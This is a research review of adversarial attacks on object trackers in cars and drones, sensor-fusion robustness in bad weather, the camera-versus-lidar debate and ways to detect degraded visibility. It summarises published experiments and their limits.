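On 20 video clips, the attack needed to fool the detector for an average of two to three consecutive frames to succeed, and three frames gave nearly 100% success. An attack that only hid the car succeeded in at most about 25% of cases until it lasted long enough to delete the track. The researchers digitally edited recorded video with full access to the detector, and they hand-picked suitable clips. A physical attack would need one patch to erase the real box and create the false one at the same time.

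An attack that only hides objects deletes a track by causing enough consecutive misses, so an overall success rate is a misleading way to express what it needs. Jia and colleagues estimated that such an attack would need a success rate above 98%, because a single detection in 60 frames keeps the track alive. But a patch that fools the detector in half of all frames deletes the track if 60 of those frames are consecutive. And if misses were independent, even a 98% success rate would produce 60 in a row only 30% of the time. The number of misses needed also depends on the tracker's settings, and the stop-sign simulations described earlier included a setting from the Apollo driving software that deletes a track after only six.

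Deleting tracks earlier would shorten the life of a hijacked track, but the tracker would also lose more pedestrians behind vans. If it confirmed tracks faster, it would start tracking the real car again sooner but would also accept more false tracks.

### Flooding a tracker with false objects

Wu and colleagues found that attacking the detector alone is enough to compromise the tracker. This appears to contradict the previous result, but the two are compatible because the attack creates false boxes rather than hiding objects. It raises the confidence of the detector's candidate boxes and shrinks them, so fewer overlap and non-maximum suppression removes fewer. The attack ran for 300 consecutive frames on each of seven simulated maps and adjusted its changes to the image at every frame. False boxes that last this long can pass a confirmation rule.

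They tested four trackers (SORT, Deep SORT, StrongSORT and OC-SORT) with two detectors, YOLOv3 and YOLOv4. With YOLOv3, HOTA fell from 53–56% to 15–17%. With YOLOv4, which produced fewer and larger false boxes, it fell to 25–27%. The four trackers scored within about 2 points of each other on each detector, so the choice of tracker gave almost no protection.

The worst MOTA was −772.6%. MOTA is 1 minus the number of errors per true object position, so this score means 8.726 errors for every true position. Misses and identity switches together can account for at most one error per true position, so at least 7.7 of the 8.7 were false objects. MOTA can fall this low because nothing limits how many false objects a tracker can report. A tracker that reported nothing would have scored 0%. HOTA can't fall below zero because false objects enter only the denominator of its detection score, so it gives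 a better idea of how much correct tracking was left.

The experiment is limited because Wu and colleagues altered the images digitally, in a simulator, and used detectors that were several years old. They also tested a fixed pattern that the attacker could add to every frame, which generally did less harm. With that pattern, YOLOv3 mostly labelled the false objects as birds and YOLOv4 labelled them as chairs. A driving system that tracks only road users could discard many of them, although an attacker could aim for the "car" label instead.

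### Swapping identities by walking

An attacker can confuse a tracker without fooling the detector. Wang, Man and colleagues showed that a person can transfer their tracker-assigned identity to somebody else by moving in an unexpected way, while every detection box remains correct. The attack exploits the matching step, which pairs tracks with boxes to get the best total overlap.

In one version, the attacker hurries up behind another pedestrian, the target, and stops abruptly. Suppose both boxes are half a metre wide and the attacker stops at 0 m, but the filter, extrapolating from the earlier movement, predicted 0.35 m. The target is at 0.30 m, but its predicted position is 0.15 m because of an ordinary error. The correct pairing has IoUs of 0.18 and 0.54, a total of 0.71. The swapped pairing has 0.54 and 0.82, a total of 1.36, so the tracker exchanges the two identities. The sudden stop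 would not have been enough without the existing error, because with an exact prediction for the target, the correct pairing would have had the higher total, 1.18 to 1.07.

In the simulator, software calculated the attacker's path step by step using full knowledge of SORT, and the attack on SORT always worked. The same paths worked against five other trackers in 45% to 93% of runs. In the real trials, people used one of two simple manoeuvres, either stopping suddenly behind the target or speeding up as the target passed. The table gives the rate of identity transfer with and without an attack when the pedestrians crossed in front of a stopped car.

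| Tracker | Uses appearance | Simulation | Real, similar clothes | Real, different clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | No | 100% / 15% | 37.5% / 16% | 37.5% / 16% |
| ByteTrack | No | 45% / 16% | 37.5% / 16% | 32.5% / 16% |
| OC-SORT | No | 69% / 15% | 35% / 10% | 40% / 12% |
| Deep OC-SORT | Yes | 74% / 15% | 30% / 12% | 32.5% / 8% |
| BoT-SORT | Yes | 78% / 12% | 37.5% / 10% | 17.5% / 2% |
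| StrongSORT | Yes | 77% / 6% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The second figure in each cell matters because some identities would have switched without the attack. In the real trials, the attack roughly doubled the error rate of SORT and ByteTrack. Different clothes helped BoT-SORT but not Deep OC-SORT. The attack worked on StrongSORT in only one real scenario, when similarly dressed people walked alongside a moving car, and then in just 15% of trials. It worked in 77% of simulated trials, which is a reason for caution because a robot could follow a calculated path more precisely than a person can. Each real scenario included only 40 attacks, and the researchers analysed the recordings afterwards without testing whether the attacks would have affected a car's braking.

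Wang, Man and colleagues suggest that depth measurements could separate two people whose boxes overlap in the image. They also consider tuning the filter to account for sudden stops, but warn that this could cause more identity switches in ordinary traffic.

### Attacks on query-based trackers

Query-based trackers rely on learned information carried from frame to frame instead of a Kalman filter, and an attacker can corrupt that information. Bouzidi and colleagues developed two ways to do this. One fills the tracker's limited number of track queries with false objects that resemble existing tracks, leaving too few queries for real objects. The other changes the image so that each query no longer resembles its previous state, which prevents the tracker from linking the object to its existing track.

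Researchers tested five trackers on pedestrian videos, with changes of at most 8 brightness levels out of 255. On a set of very crowded scenes, corrupting the memory of one tracker, MeMOTR, cut its HOTA tracking score from 69.6 to 37.7. In an example from another set, a single altered frame made MeMOTR drop every track. Although the following frames were clean, it began to form new tracks only 15 frames later, which is half a second at 30 frames a second.

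Bouzidi and colleagues argue that tracking-by-detection limits such damage because it matches boxes afresh in every frame. The hijacking results suggest that this protects only partly, since a false velocity also outlasts the altered frames. Older attacks designed for tracking-by-detection had mixed results against the query-based trackers. In the crowded scenes, the hijacking attack lowered the HOTA of one such tracker, MOTRv2, only from 59.6 to 58.3, but that of its predecessor, MOTR, from 55.1 to 43.6.

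The new attacks are not always better than simpler ones. Daedalus, an older method that floods a detector with false boxes, reduced MOTRv2's HOTA to 29.3 in the same scenes, compared with 29.6 for the new flooding attack. Against MeMOTR, however, Daedalus left HOTA at 62.5. The attacker also needs full access to the tracker and about 3 seconds of computation per frame on a powerful graphics card, which is far too slow for live video. Bouzidi and colleagues simulated two physical versions, one using sound waves to blur the camera's image and one using radio interference to add coloured stripes to it. These lowered HOTA by 5 to 19 points in the crowded scenes, but nobody has yet shown them working against a tracker in a moving vehicle.

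### Pulling a drone towards its target

The strongest evidence of a tracker attack on commercial products comes from drones that follow a person. Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, made such drones fly too close by opening a printed umbrella. The drone keeps its distance by keeping the person's box the same size in the image. If the pattern makes the tracker lock onto a region only $r$ times as wide as the person, the drone moves forward from its original distance $D$ until that region fills the original box, at a distance of

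$$D' = r\,D$$

A region half as wide halves the drone's distance. The researchers counted 0.5 m as close enough to crash, so drawing a drone into the umbrella from 12 m away would require a region about a twenty-fourth as wide. Some of their patterns therefore nest smaller targets inside larger ones, so that the box keeps shrinking as the drone approaches.

When the attacker had full access to the tracker, these nested patterns brought the drone within 0.5 m in every trial, while the simpler patterns never did. However, an experimenter carried the drone forward by hand, instead of flying it, until the box returned to its original size. The researchers also reported 100% success at bringing it within 9 m, the range of a net gun, but that figure means little because several trials started closer than that.

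They then flew three commercial drones ten times each, without access to their software. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 m away. It came within 9 m in six flights and within 6 m in three, but never crashed. The smaller DJI Neo and HoverAir X1, which follow from only about 2 m away, crashed in six and eight flights respectively. Only one of the umbrellas worked on these drones, and it had a simpler pattern that looked like a standing person. In tests on recorded video, such patterns succeeded 33.9% of the time on average, no better than a photograph of the person being followed (36.0%). Flying the same drones against an umbrella with an ordinary photograph on it would show whether the attack needs an adversarial pattern.

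Software that checks whether a track behaves consistently gave little protection. One such defence, PercepGuard, detected 60.7% of the original attacks but only 2.8% after the researchers redesigned the patterns to evade it. Another, VOGUES, flagged 52.4% of the redesigned attacks but also flagged 66.3% of harmless umbrellas.

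## Do more sensors or better training make perception robust?

A second sensor helps when it still registers an object that the first has lost. If the data contain some trace of the object but the network has not learned to recognise it, better training helps. Researchers have measured gains from both, but in some cases an extra sensor made detection worse. Tesla relies on cameras and training, while Waymo combines cameras with lidar and radar, and published experiments partly support both approaches.

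### Early, feature-level and late fusion

Early fusion combines raw measurements before any detector runs. For example, software can match each lidar point to a camera pixel, attach the pixel's colour to the point and give the coloured points to one detector. This keeps faint evidence from both sensors. But every point must be matched to the right pixel, and where fog has removed the lidar points, there is nothing to attach the colour to.

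In feature-level fusion, each sensor has its own network, which turns its data into a grid of learned numbers called features. BEVFusion, the camera-lidar detector that did best on nuScenes-C, places both sets of features on one bird's-eye-view grid, a map of the car's surroundings seen from above. Lidar measures distance, so each point's position on the map is known. For each camera pixel, the network estimates the probability of several possible distances and spreads the pixel's features along the line of sight, weighted by those probabilities. It then stacks the two sets of features, and further layers use them to detect objects.

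Late fusion runs a complete detector for each sensor and combines the resulting boxes. Engineers can test each detector separately, and one can keep working if the other fails. But each detector discards weak evidence before the results are combined. If the camera and lidar detectors both give a pedestrian a score of 0.4 and both thresholds are 0.5, neither detector outputs a box for her, even though two weak detections in the same place are fairly good evidence of a real object.

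### How a reliability weight shifts trust

The simplest way to combine two sensors by reliability is to give each a weight proportional to 1 divided by its variance. The Kalman gain balances a prediction and a measurement in a similar way.

Suppose a pedestrian is 20 m away. The lidar measures 20 m with a variance of 0.04 m², and the camera estimates 22 m with a variance of 4 m². Weighting each sensor by the inverse of its variance gives the lidar 99% of the weight and a combined estimate of 20.02 m. In fog, the lidar returns a false echo at 8 m. If the variances stay the same, the combined estimate drops to 8.1 m. If the software detects the fog and raises the lidar's variance to 36 m², the camera gets 90% of the weight and the estimate is 20.6 m.

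Feature-level networks can learn such weights. Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection*, started from BEVFusion and separated what the two sensors have in common, such as an object's position and size, from what only one of them provides. One encoder processes both sensors' features, and training penalises differences between its two outputs. The network can then fill in shared information that one sensor has lost from the other. Three sub-networks, called experts, specialise in the camera, the lidar and the combination, and a small router weights their outputs:

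$$F_{\text{out}} = W_c F_c + W_l F_l + W_{cl} F_{cl} \qquad W_c + W_l + W_{cl} = 1$$

When the lidar data look damaged, the router can give more weight to the camera expert. The extra parts reduced speed only from 4.0 to 3.9 frames a second, and accuracy on clean data rose by 1 point. However, penalising differences between outputs can fail because two outputs that are both zero incur no penalty. Without an extra detection task to keep the shared features informative, the network became less robust than plain BEVFusion.

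### Dependence on lidar

Fusion is most useful when one sensor's data is badly degraded. Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, tested this by degrading the camera or lidar data in nuScenes recordings without retraining the network. For the camera, they blurred parts of each image to match dirt patterns from real lenses. A camera-only version of the detector fell from 35.6 to 20.9 mAP, while the fused version fell only from 68.5 to 65.7, still slightly better than lidar alone.

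For the lidar, they deleted points at random and left the camera clean:

| Lidar points deleted | Lidar only | Camera and lidar | Gain from the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64.7 | 68.5 | 3.8 |
| 30% | 62.6 | 67.3 | 4.7 |
| 60% | 56.9 | 64.0 | 7.0 |
| 80% | 48.1 | 59.1 | 11.0 |
| 90% | 34.1 | 50.1 | 16.0 |

A lidar that has lost 90% of its points scores almost as well as six clean cameras, but the average score doesn't show delays in detection. In one scene, the fused detector found an object that the damaged lidar alone missed until five samples later, when the object was closer. nuScenes has two labelled samples a second, so the delay was 2.5 seconds, in which a vehicle moving at 36 km/h travels 25 m.

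Kumar and colleagues conclude that BEVFusion relies more on lidar than on cameras. Their scores don't quite establish this, because blurring part of an image and deleting 90% of a point cloud are not equal amounts of damage. Ding and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They narrowed the lidar's field of view and left all six cameras working:

| Lidar coverage | Share of the full circle | BEVFusion's score | Share of its clean score |
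|---|---|---|---|
| 360° | 100% | 68.5 | 100% |
| 240° | 67% | 40.3 | 59% |
| 180° | 50% | 31.0 | 45% |
| 120° | 33% | 22.0 | 32% |
| 90° | 25% | 16.4 | 24% |

The score falls almost in proportion to the lidar's coverage, which suggests that BEVFusion detected very little wherever it had only cameras. With a single lidar beam instead of 32, it scored 11.3, less than a third of the camera-only version's score. This is probably because almost every object in training came with lidar points, so the network didn't learn to detect objects without them. Random deletion hides this weakness because it usually leaves a few points on each nearby object. Thick fog is more like the narrowed view, because it removes every point beyond a certain distance.

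The reliability weights helped, but Ding and colleagues' fused network still scored only 24.6 with 90 degrees of lidar coverage and 22.8 with one beam. In both cases, a separate camera-only backup detector would probably have done better.

### Shared blind spots

A second sensor helps less when the same obstacle blocks both. If two sensors each miss 10% of pedestrians and their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian 1% of the time. But if half of each sensor's misses happen because a parked van hides the pedestrian from both, then both miss the pedestrian at least 5% of the time, or at least five times as often.

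Weather creates the same problem. Ding and colleagues simulated heavy fog, snow and motion blur on the camera alone, the lidar alone and both together. The table shows how many points BEVFusion lost from its score of 68.5 on clean data.

| Condition | Camera affected | Lidar affected | Sum of the two | Both affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 2.6 | 5.2 | 7.8 | 9.6 |
| Snow | 5.5 | 3.7 | 9.2 | 12.1 |
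| Motion blur | 4.3 | 10.9 | 15.2 | 17.7 |

In each case, the loss from damaging both sensors was larger than the sum of the losses from damaging each one alone, because neither could make up for the other. Experiments that damage one sensor at a time, like Kumar and colleagues', therefore underestimate how much real fog harms a fused detector. The reliability weights reduced the loss to 5.6 points in fog, but only to 11.1 in snow and 16.7 with motion blur. Ding and colleagues report that their network still fails where heavy corruption wipes out the same region in both sensors' data. Changing the weights can't help there, because neither sensor has any information about that region.

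### Sensors that are out of line

Fusion also depends on knowing exactly which way each sensor faces. If a lidar's mounting rotates by half a degree, its points move by 35 cm at a distance of 40 m. In the nuScenes front camera's image, that shift is about 10 pixels, and a pedestrian half a metre wide at the same distance spans 14. Most of her lidar points would then land on the background beside her.

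Poorly synchronised sensors can harm detection more than bad weather. Song and colleagues tested their camera-lidar detector, RoboDistill, on nuScenes-C. Its score fell from 70.5 on clean data to 68.0 in simulated fog and 59.9 when the sensors were out of sync. Its lidar-only version scores 65.1 on clean data, so a car with poorly synchronised sensors could do better by ignoring the camera. RoboFusion, RoboDistill's predecessor, fell from 69.9 to 40.9 in the same synchronisation test.

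### When a snow-covered camera makes detection worse

Researchers can use the K-Radar recordings to test reliability weights in real bad weather. In *RAF*, Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026) added a camera to L4DR and 3D-LRF, two detectors that combine lidar with 4D radar. They divided the recordings by whether the image was clear, partly obscured by snow, rain or fog, or showed nothing.

Park and colleagues' method estimates the reliability $R$ of each part of the image, from 0 to 1, and multiplies the camera's features there by $0.2 + 0.8R$. A completely unreliable region keeps a fifth of its strength. They had no labels showing which pixels were reliable, so they trained the software to compare image features with lidar-radar features from the same place. The two should match in a clear image and not in a fully obscured one. They then used the similarity scores as targets to train a small network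 that estimates reliability from the image alone.

The table gives bird's-eye-view average precision for cars.

| Detector | Clear image | Partly obscured | Fully obscured |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4DR, lidar and radar | 77.0 | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| L4DR, camera added | 80.2 | 78.1 | 55.6 |
| L4DR, camera with reliability map | 80.4 | 82.1 | 59.0 |
| 3D-LRF, lidar and radar | 68.8 | 73.0 | 38.8 |
| 3D-LRF, camera added | 70.4 | 65.5 | 30.8 |
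| 3D-LRF, camera with reliability map | 72.2 | 74.5 | 38.4 |

Simply adding the camera to the lidar and radar raised the score when images were clear and lowered it when they were obscured. The reliability map removed nearly all of that loss. When the image was fully obscured, the map roughly restored the score of the lidar and radar alone, which was the best possible result. Its largest benefit over plain fusion came with partly obscured images, where it can suppress a patch of snow on the lens and still use the rest of the picture.

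The network has to be trained explicitly to estimate reliability. When Park and colleagues trained the map only to improve detection, without the similarity targets, L4DR scored 76.4 overall, below the 77.5 it achieved with no camera. With the targets, it scored 82.0. Allowing for small alignment errors contributed 1.8 points. During training, the software searches a window five pixels wide on the feature grid for the best match to each lidar-radar feature. Widening the window to seven pixels lowered the score because it let features match the wrong part of the image.

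Adding the camera slowed L4DR from 5.4 to 4.3 frames a second, and adding the reliability map slowed it only slightly more, to 4.2. Park and colleagues scored only cars, in a strip extending 6.4 m to each side, so the results don't show how well the method detects pedestrians or anything outside that strip. The map rates only the camera's reliability, so if fog blinds the lidar, the method doesn't reduce the lidar's influence.

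### What better training and restoration achieve

Developers can also prepare the network for bad data or repair the data before detection. The table gives one result for each of four approaches, taken from Li and colleagues; He, Liu and colleagues (2025); *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather*; and Song and colleagues. The scores come from different benchmarks, so they can be compared only within a row.

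| Approach | Result in bad weather | Clean accuracy | Speed in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated snow and wet ground added to training with light fog | 50.6 to 56.1, average of six real conditions | 67.3 to 67.9 | Unchanged |
| Image and lidar restoration, with new fusion layers | 44.6 to 73.4, simulated fog | 85.9 to 85.1 | 6.2 to 4.3 frames a second |
| Radar-guided repair of lidar features during use | 66.0 to 72.7, real weather absent from training | Unchanged at 68.4 | 29.5 to 70.9 ms per frame |
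| Distillation from a large vision model | 68.8 in simulated rain | 67.5 to 70.5 | 6.2 to 3.0 frames a second |

**Weather simulation** adds no work for the finished car because it only changes training. The result in the table compares two versions of L4DR. One was trained on clear scenes and light simulated fog, and the other also on light simulated snow and wet ground. The added variety improved detection in real weather without lowering the clear-weather score.

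Training on simulated hardware faults can help even more. When Ding and colleagues included narrowed lidar views in training, their network's score with 180 degrees of coverage rose from 36.9 to 49.6. Changing the design of BEVFusion had raised it only from 31.0 to 36.9. Training therefore helped more than the new architecture did, at least for a fault the engineers had anticipated.

**Restoration** tries to turn a bad image or point cloud back into a clean one. He and colleagues use a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise. In training, it receives a clean image $x$ mixed with random noise $\epsilon$:

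$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

As the step $t$ increases, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls and the image becomes mostly noise. The network also receives a weather-damaged version of the image and learns to predict the noise. In the car, the network starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by the damaged image. He and colleagues cut the usual 1,000 steps to 10. A second network then adds lidar points to objects that a detector has found in the restored image.

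However, the restored image is a guess. The network may mistake a faint coat in fog for noise, or sharpen a dark patch into a person. The lidar step is also risky because it adds points wherever the camera detects an object. If the detection is wrong, the added points will match it, and software that compares the two sensors will find no conflict.

He and colleagues also tested detectors trained on KITTI on 442 real fog samples from Seeing Through Fog, without retraining. Their system scored 31.9, compared with 4.3 for Focals Conv, the camera-lidar detector it builds on, and 30.5 for SECOND, a simple lidar-only detector. Restoration therefore raised the fused detector's score by 27.6 points, but left it only 1.4 points ahead of a detector that never used the camera. The low scores can't all be due to fog, since the recordings also come from different roads and sensors than the training data.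 Results in simulated fog also didn't reliably predict which detector would do better in real fog. PV-RCNN, another lidar detector, beat SECOND by 79.5 to 74.1 in KITTI-C's simulated fog but lost by 13.8 to 30.5 in real fog.

**Adaptation during use** adjusts the processing to current conditions as the car drives. Li and colleagues' method repairs the lidar features in each frame with a three-step diffusion process guided by the radar features. Its training uses two fixed networks. One is a detector trained only on clear weather, which must still be able to find the objects from the repaired features. The other is a classifier that checks whether those features look like clear-weather data. In the car, the classifier can also be used to skip the repair when the weather is clear. This cut the average time per frame from 70.9 to 59.6 ms but lost about a quarter of the gain in unfamiliar weather.

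The method also beat L4DR, 37.9 to 30.6, when Li and colleagues trained on light snow and tested in real heavy snow. It did slightly worse than L4DR in heavy simulated snow (32.8 to 34.2), perhaps because too little of the lidar signal was left to repair. In the extra 41 ms per frame, a vehicle at 97 km/h travels about 1.1 m.

A more radical form of adaptation changes the network's weights while the car is driving. There are no labels on the road, so the software needs a substitute goal, such as making the network less uncertain. For a detection with confidence $p$, the uncertainty is

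$$H = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

Reducing $H$ pushes a score of 0.7 towards 1, but it also pushes a score of 0.3 towards 0, so a pedestrian who is already hard to detect can become even harder to detect. Each training step also takes roughly three times as much computation as a detection, and the car ends up running a network that its maker has never tested. Li and colleagues avoid these problems by keeping all the weights fixed after training.

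**Distillation** trains one network to imitate another. Song and colleagues used the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a large vision model trained on 11 million images, as the teacher for a lidar network. The student learns from the correct labels and from the probability the teacher gives each class. A setting called temperature makes those probabilities more even. Song and colleagues set it to 4, which would turn teacher probabilities of 0.90 for pedestrian, 0.07 for cyclist and 0.03 for everything else into 0.51, 0.27 and 0.22, so the student also learns that this pedestrian looks somewhat like a cyclist. The teacher's influence shrinks as its original probabilities become more even. It would be 65% of its maximum in this example and zero if all three probabilities were equal.

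The vision model also runs in the car, which explains the lower speed. A compact version kept almost all of the accuracy on clean data (70.1) and ran at 5.8 frames a second, so the extra computation can be small.

The gain in robustness is less certain, because the vision model's pretraining included the same simulated corruptions as the test. Without that pretraining, the detector scored 66.2 in nuScenes-C's rain and 57.9 in its strong sunlight. BEVFusion, which had neither that pretraining nor a large vision model, scored 66.1 in rain and 64.4 in sunlight in Dong and colleagues' tests. The two detectors differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that pretraining on simulated weather improved robustness more than the vision model's size did.

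### The case for cameras alone

Tesla's driving software uses cameras but not lidar or radar. Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, have defended this choice with four main arguments: people drive by sight, so cameras and a good enough neural network should be sufficient; sensors that disagree add noise and force the software to choose between them; cameras are cheap, so Tesla can collect video from a very large fleet and train on rare events; and "photon counting" lets the software cope with glare.

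The first argument shows only that a human brain can drive by sight, and only as safely as humans do. Human vision is a low standard at night, when most fatal pedestrian crashes in the United States happen. A car has some advantages over a driver, since its cameras cover every direction and it doesn't get distracted. In the IIHS tests at night, the Subaru, with two cameras, did far better than the Honda and the Mazda, which also had radar. Good camera software can therefore outperform bad software with more sensors, at least at 40 km/h.

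Park and colleagues' results partly support the second argument, since they show that adding a sensor without judging its reliability can make detection worse. But the camera did the harm in that case, and a trained reliability map removed most of it. Leaving out the other sensors ends the disagreement between sensors but doesn't correct the camera's errors. If a camera places a lorry at 60 m when it is actually at 40 m, a car with no other sensors has no other measurement to reveal the error.

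The camera-only results on nuScenes best support the third argument. The camera-only version of BEVFusion scored 35.6, while that of RoboDistill, which uses a large pretrained vision model, scored 53.3. Their lidar-only versions scored almost the same, 64.7 and 65.1. Better visual training may therefore have closed more than half of the gap between camera and lidar, although the two camera networks also differ in design. nuScenes contains only about five and a half hours of driving, far too little to show what a camera network could learn from a large fleet. But more data will not help where the image contains no trace of the object.

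### What photon counting can and cannot do

An ordinary camera passes its pixel readings through an image signal processor, which adjusts brightness and colour to make a picture that looks good to people. Musk has said that Tesla's software skips this step and works from the raw readings. The term "photon counting" is slightly misleading for this approach, because a normal pixel measures accumulated charge and does not count individual photons.

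Raw camera readings can preserve brightness differences that a processed image loses. Suppose a camera covers a brightness range of 100,000 to 1, and the processor compresses that range into the 256 levels of an ordinary image, with an equal ratio between neighboring levels. Each level is then about 4.6% brighter than the one below, so a trailer 2% darker than the sky would often get the same level as the sky. The raw readings keep the 2% difference, and a network could detect it by combining many pixels.

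But raw readings cannot undo saturation or lens flare, because both occur before any processing. Photon counting can therefore reduce only the glare problems that processing causes. Its value could be tested by training the same network on raw and processed versions of the same recordings and comparing the results in low sun. NHTSA's inquiry into how Tesla's software handles glare covers the whole system, so it may not isolate the effect of photon counting.

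### The case for independent measurements

Waymo argues, in its account of the lessons from its driverless miles, that cameras, lidar and radar have different strengths. Lidar measures distance directly, so it can detect a solid surface ahead even if no network recognises the object. A network that relies on camera images has to infer distance, and it can misjudge both what an unfamiliar object is and how far away it is.

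The experiments in bad weather mostly support this. When Park and colleagues added lidar to CRN, a network that combines cameras and radar, its score on K-Radar rose from 41.5 to 66.4 overall, but only from 40.4 to 49.1 in heavy snow. They had to discard the radar's height measurements to fit CRN's design, so lidar may have helped more than it would alongside a full 4D radar. Scores for 3D detection also favour lidar because they reward accurate distances, though a 2 m error in the distance to a pedestrian 40 m away may not matter if the car still brakes.

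More sensors do not guarantee better decisions. Uber's car in Tempe and the Waymo cars in the flood and closed-lane recalls all combined several kinds of sensor and still made errors. The known errors came mostly after detection, so these cases are poor evidence against lidar, but they show how much a robotaxi's safety depends on other parts of the software.

### Tesla's version 15

Tesla began sending version 15 of its Full Self-Driving software to early-access users on 21 November 2026, promising "25x better handling of safety critical cases". Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces the release notes, where Tesla instead describes the improvement as a 25-fold better "critical intervention rate" and attributes it to a new vision encoder trained on millions of internet videos. The notes also list better detection of small animals, debris and potholes, and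 better avoidance of deep standing water.

The 25-fold figure is Tesla's own, and the announcement gives no baseline, mileage or definition of a critical intervention. If the previous version needed one every 10,000 miles, a 25-fold improvement would mean one every 250,000 miles. Showing with 95% confidence that the new rate was at least that good would take about 750,000 miles without a critical intervention. Tesla could collect that mileage quickly, but outsiders would also need to know which roads and weather it covered.

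The intervention rate depends on the driver as well as the software. According to the same release notes, version 15 makes driver monitoring less strict in the higher-speed driving profiles. A driver who pays less attention may intervene less often, which would improve the figure without making the car safer. Even if the 25-fold gain is real, it is between two camera-only versions, so it doesn't show whether lidar or radar would have improved the result further.

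### Why crash rates don't settle the dispute

Comparing Tesla's and Waymo's overall crash rates can't directly settle whether more sensors or better training makes perception robust, because the two fleets drive on different roads. Suppose fleet A has 1 crash per million miles on motorways and 4 in cities, while fleet B has 0.8 and 3.2. B's crash rate is 20% lower on both. But if A does 80% of its miles on motorways and B only 10%, their overall rates are 1.6 and 3.0, and B looks almost twice as dangerous.

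Supervision distorts the comparison further, because a human driver can prevent crashes that the software would cause, while a driverless car has no such help. If an attentive driver prevents 95% of those crashes, a system that would crash every 100,000 miles on its own will appear to crash every 2 million. Reporting differs too. A robotaxi company can record every minor bump to its own cars, but the manufacturer of a privately owned car may never learn of a minor crash. Tesla now runs robotaxis, and Teslarati reports that they operate around the clock in eight cities. Comparing them with Waymo's on the same streets would remove some of these differences if both companies reported crashes and remote assistance in the same way. The two fleets would still differ in their maps, planning software and training data as well as in their sensors.

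A controlled comparison would change only the sensors. A developer could record the same driving with cameras, lidar and radar on one car, then train matching networks on cameras alone, cameras with radar, and all three. The cameras should be as good as Tesla's and supply raw readings, so that the comparison is fair to the camera-only network. Each network would be tested on the same pedestrians and vehicles in daylight, darkness, low sun, rain and fog. The useful measurements are how far away each network establishes a confirmed track, how many objects it never detects, and how often it would brake unnecessarily. Some tests should use dummies at surveyed positions, because labels drawn from lidar data would favour the networks that use lidar.

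The developer should also repeat the training with ten and a hundred times as much video, since Tesla's argument is about scale. If the camera-only network catches up with the others in every condition as the data grow, extra sensors are mainly a substitute for training. If it stops improving in fog or on unlit roads while the networks with extra sensors still find the pedestrian in time to stop, the images lack information that lidar or radar can supply.

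## Can a system recognise that it can no longer see well enough?

A car that cannot detect a pedestrian may still avoid hitting her if its degradation detection software identifies that the view is poor and the car slows down in time. This software usually has to rely on the same sensor data that fog or glare has degraded, and the list of detected objects is of little use.

### Why an empty list is ambiguous

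A detector returns an empty list when the road is empty, and also when fog has removed every trace of the objects on it. How much an empty list proves depends on the detector's recall $r$ in the current conditions. Let $\pi$ be the probability, before the detector runs, that an object is in the car's path. If false detections are rare enough to ignore, then

$$P(\text{object} \mid \text{empty list}) = \frac{\pi\,(1-r)}{\pi\,(1-r) + (1-\pi)}$$

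Suppose $\pi$ is 1%. In clear air, with a recall of 98%, an empty list lowers the probability of an object to about 0.02%. In fog that cuts recall to 20%, the same empty list lowers it only to about 0.8%, which is 40 times as high. If the sensor is blind, the probability stays at 1%, because the empty list contains no information.

Confidence scores don't supply the missing value of $r$. Each score belongs to a detected box, so an empty list has no scores. Candidates below the threshold don't help much either, because the network is trained to give a low score to anything that doesn't look like an object, whether it is clear, empty asphalt or a grey patch of fog with a car behind it. A high score can also mislead, because a detector may assign 95% confidence to a lorry whose lights shine through the fog and return nothing for the unlit car next to it.

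### Measuring visibility

Some checks look for faults in the sensor. As a car moves, the scene moves across the image while dirt on the glass stays on the same pixels, so software can search for patches that never change. It can also detect glare by counting saturated pixels. Both checks raise false alarms. A lorry ahead travelling at the car's speed barely moves in the image, and a bright sky can saturate a third of the picture without hiding anything on the road.

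Lidar software can use the road surface as a reference. A beam that leaves the sensor 1.8 m above a flat road, tilted down by 5 degrees, should hit the road about 21 m away. An echo from 6 m may come from fog, spray or a real obstacle. No echo may mean a dirty sensor window or a wet road. One beam is weak evidence, but if road echoes stop at about the same distance in all directions across hundreds of beams, the likely cause is something in the air, such as fog.

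In daylight, a camera can estimate the density of fog from two lane markings with the same paint. Fog shrinks the brightness difference between paint and asphalt exponentially with distance. If the raw difference is $C_1$ at distance $d_1$ and $C_2$ at the greater distance $d_2$, the extinction coefficient is

$$\beta = \frac{\ln(C_1/C_2)}{d_2 - d_1}$$

With differences of 60 units at 10 m and 18 units at 30 m, $\beta$ is 0.06 per metre, which gives a visibility of 50 m. The estimate fails at night because headlights illuminate the nearer marking more strongly. Even in daylight it overstates the distance at which people can be seen, since white paint on asphalt has far more contrast than a dark coat against a wall.

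A detailed map gives the software more known objects to check its detections against. If the map lists eight signs and poles within 60 m and the detector finds only two, its recall for such objects is roughly 25%. This gives the software an estimate of $r$, which it couldn't get from the empty list. If misses were independent, a detector that normally finds each landmark 95% of the time would find two or fewer of the eight less than once in a million tries. But misses often aren't independent, because a bus in the next lane can hide six landmarks at once. An outdated map, or an error in the car's estimate of its own position, causes the same mismatch in perfect weather.

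### Uncertainty and unfamiliar inputs

A detector is calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right. To measure this, engineers sort the boxes into groups by score and average the mismatch, which gives the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\,\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\,\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of boxes in group $b$, $N$ is the total, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of the group that is correct and $\text{conf}_b$ is its average score. A low overall error can hide a high error in fog. Suppose a test set has 1,000 boxes, all scored at 0.9. Of the 800 from clear weather, 720 are correct, and of the 200 from fog, 120 are correct. The error is 0.06 overall but 0.30 in fog. Calibration also covers only the boxes that the detector outputs, so a perfectly calibrated detector can still miss 80% of pedestrians.

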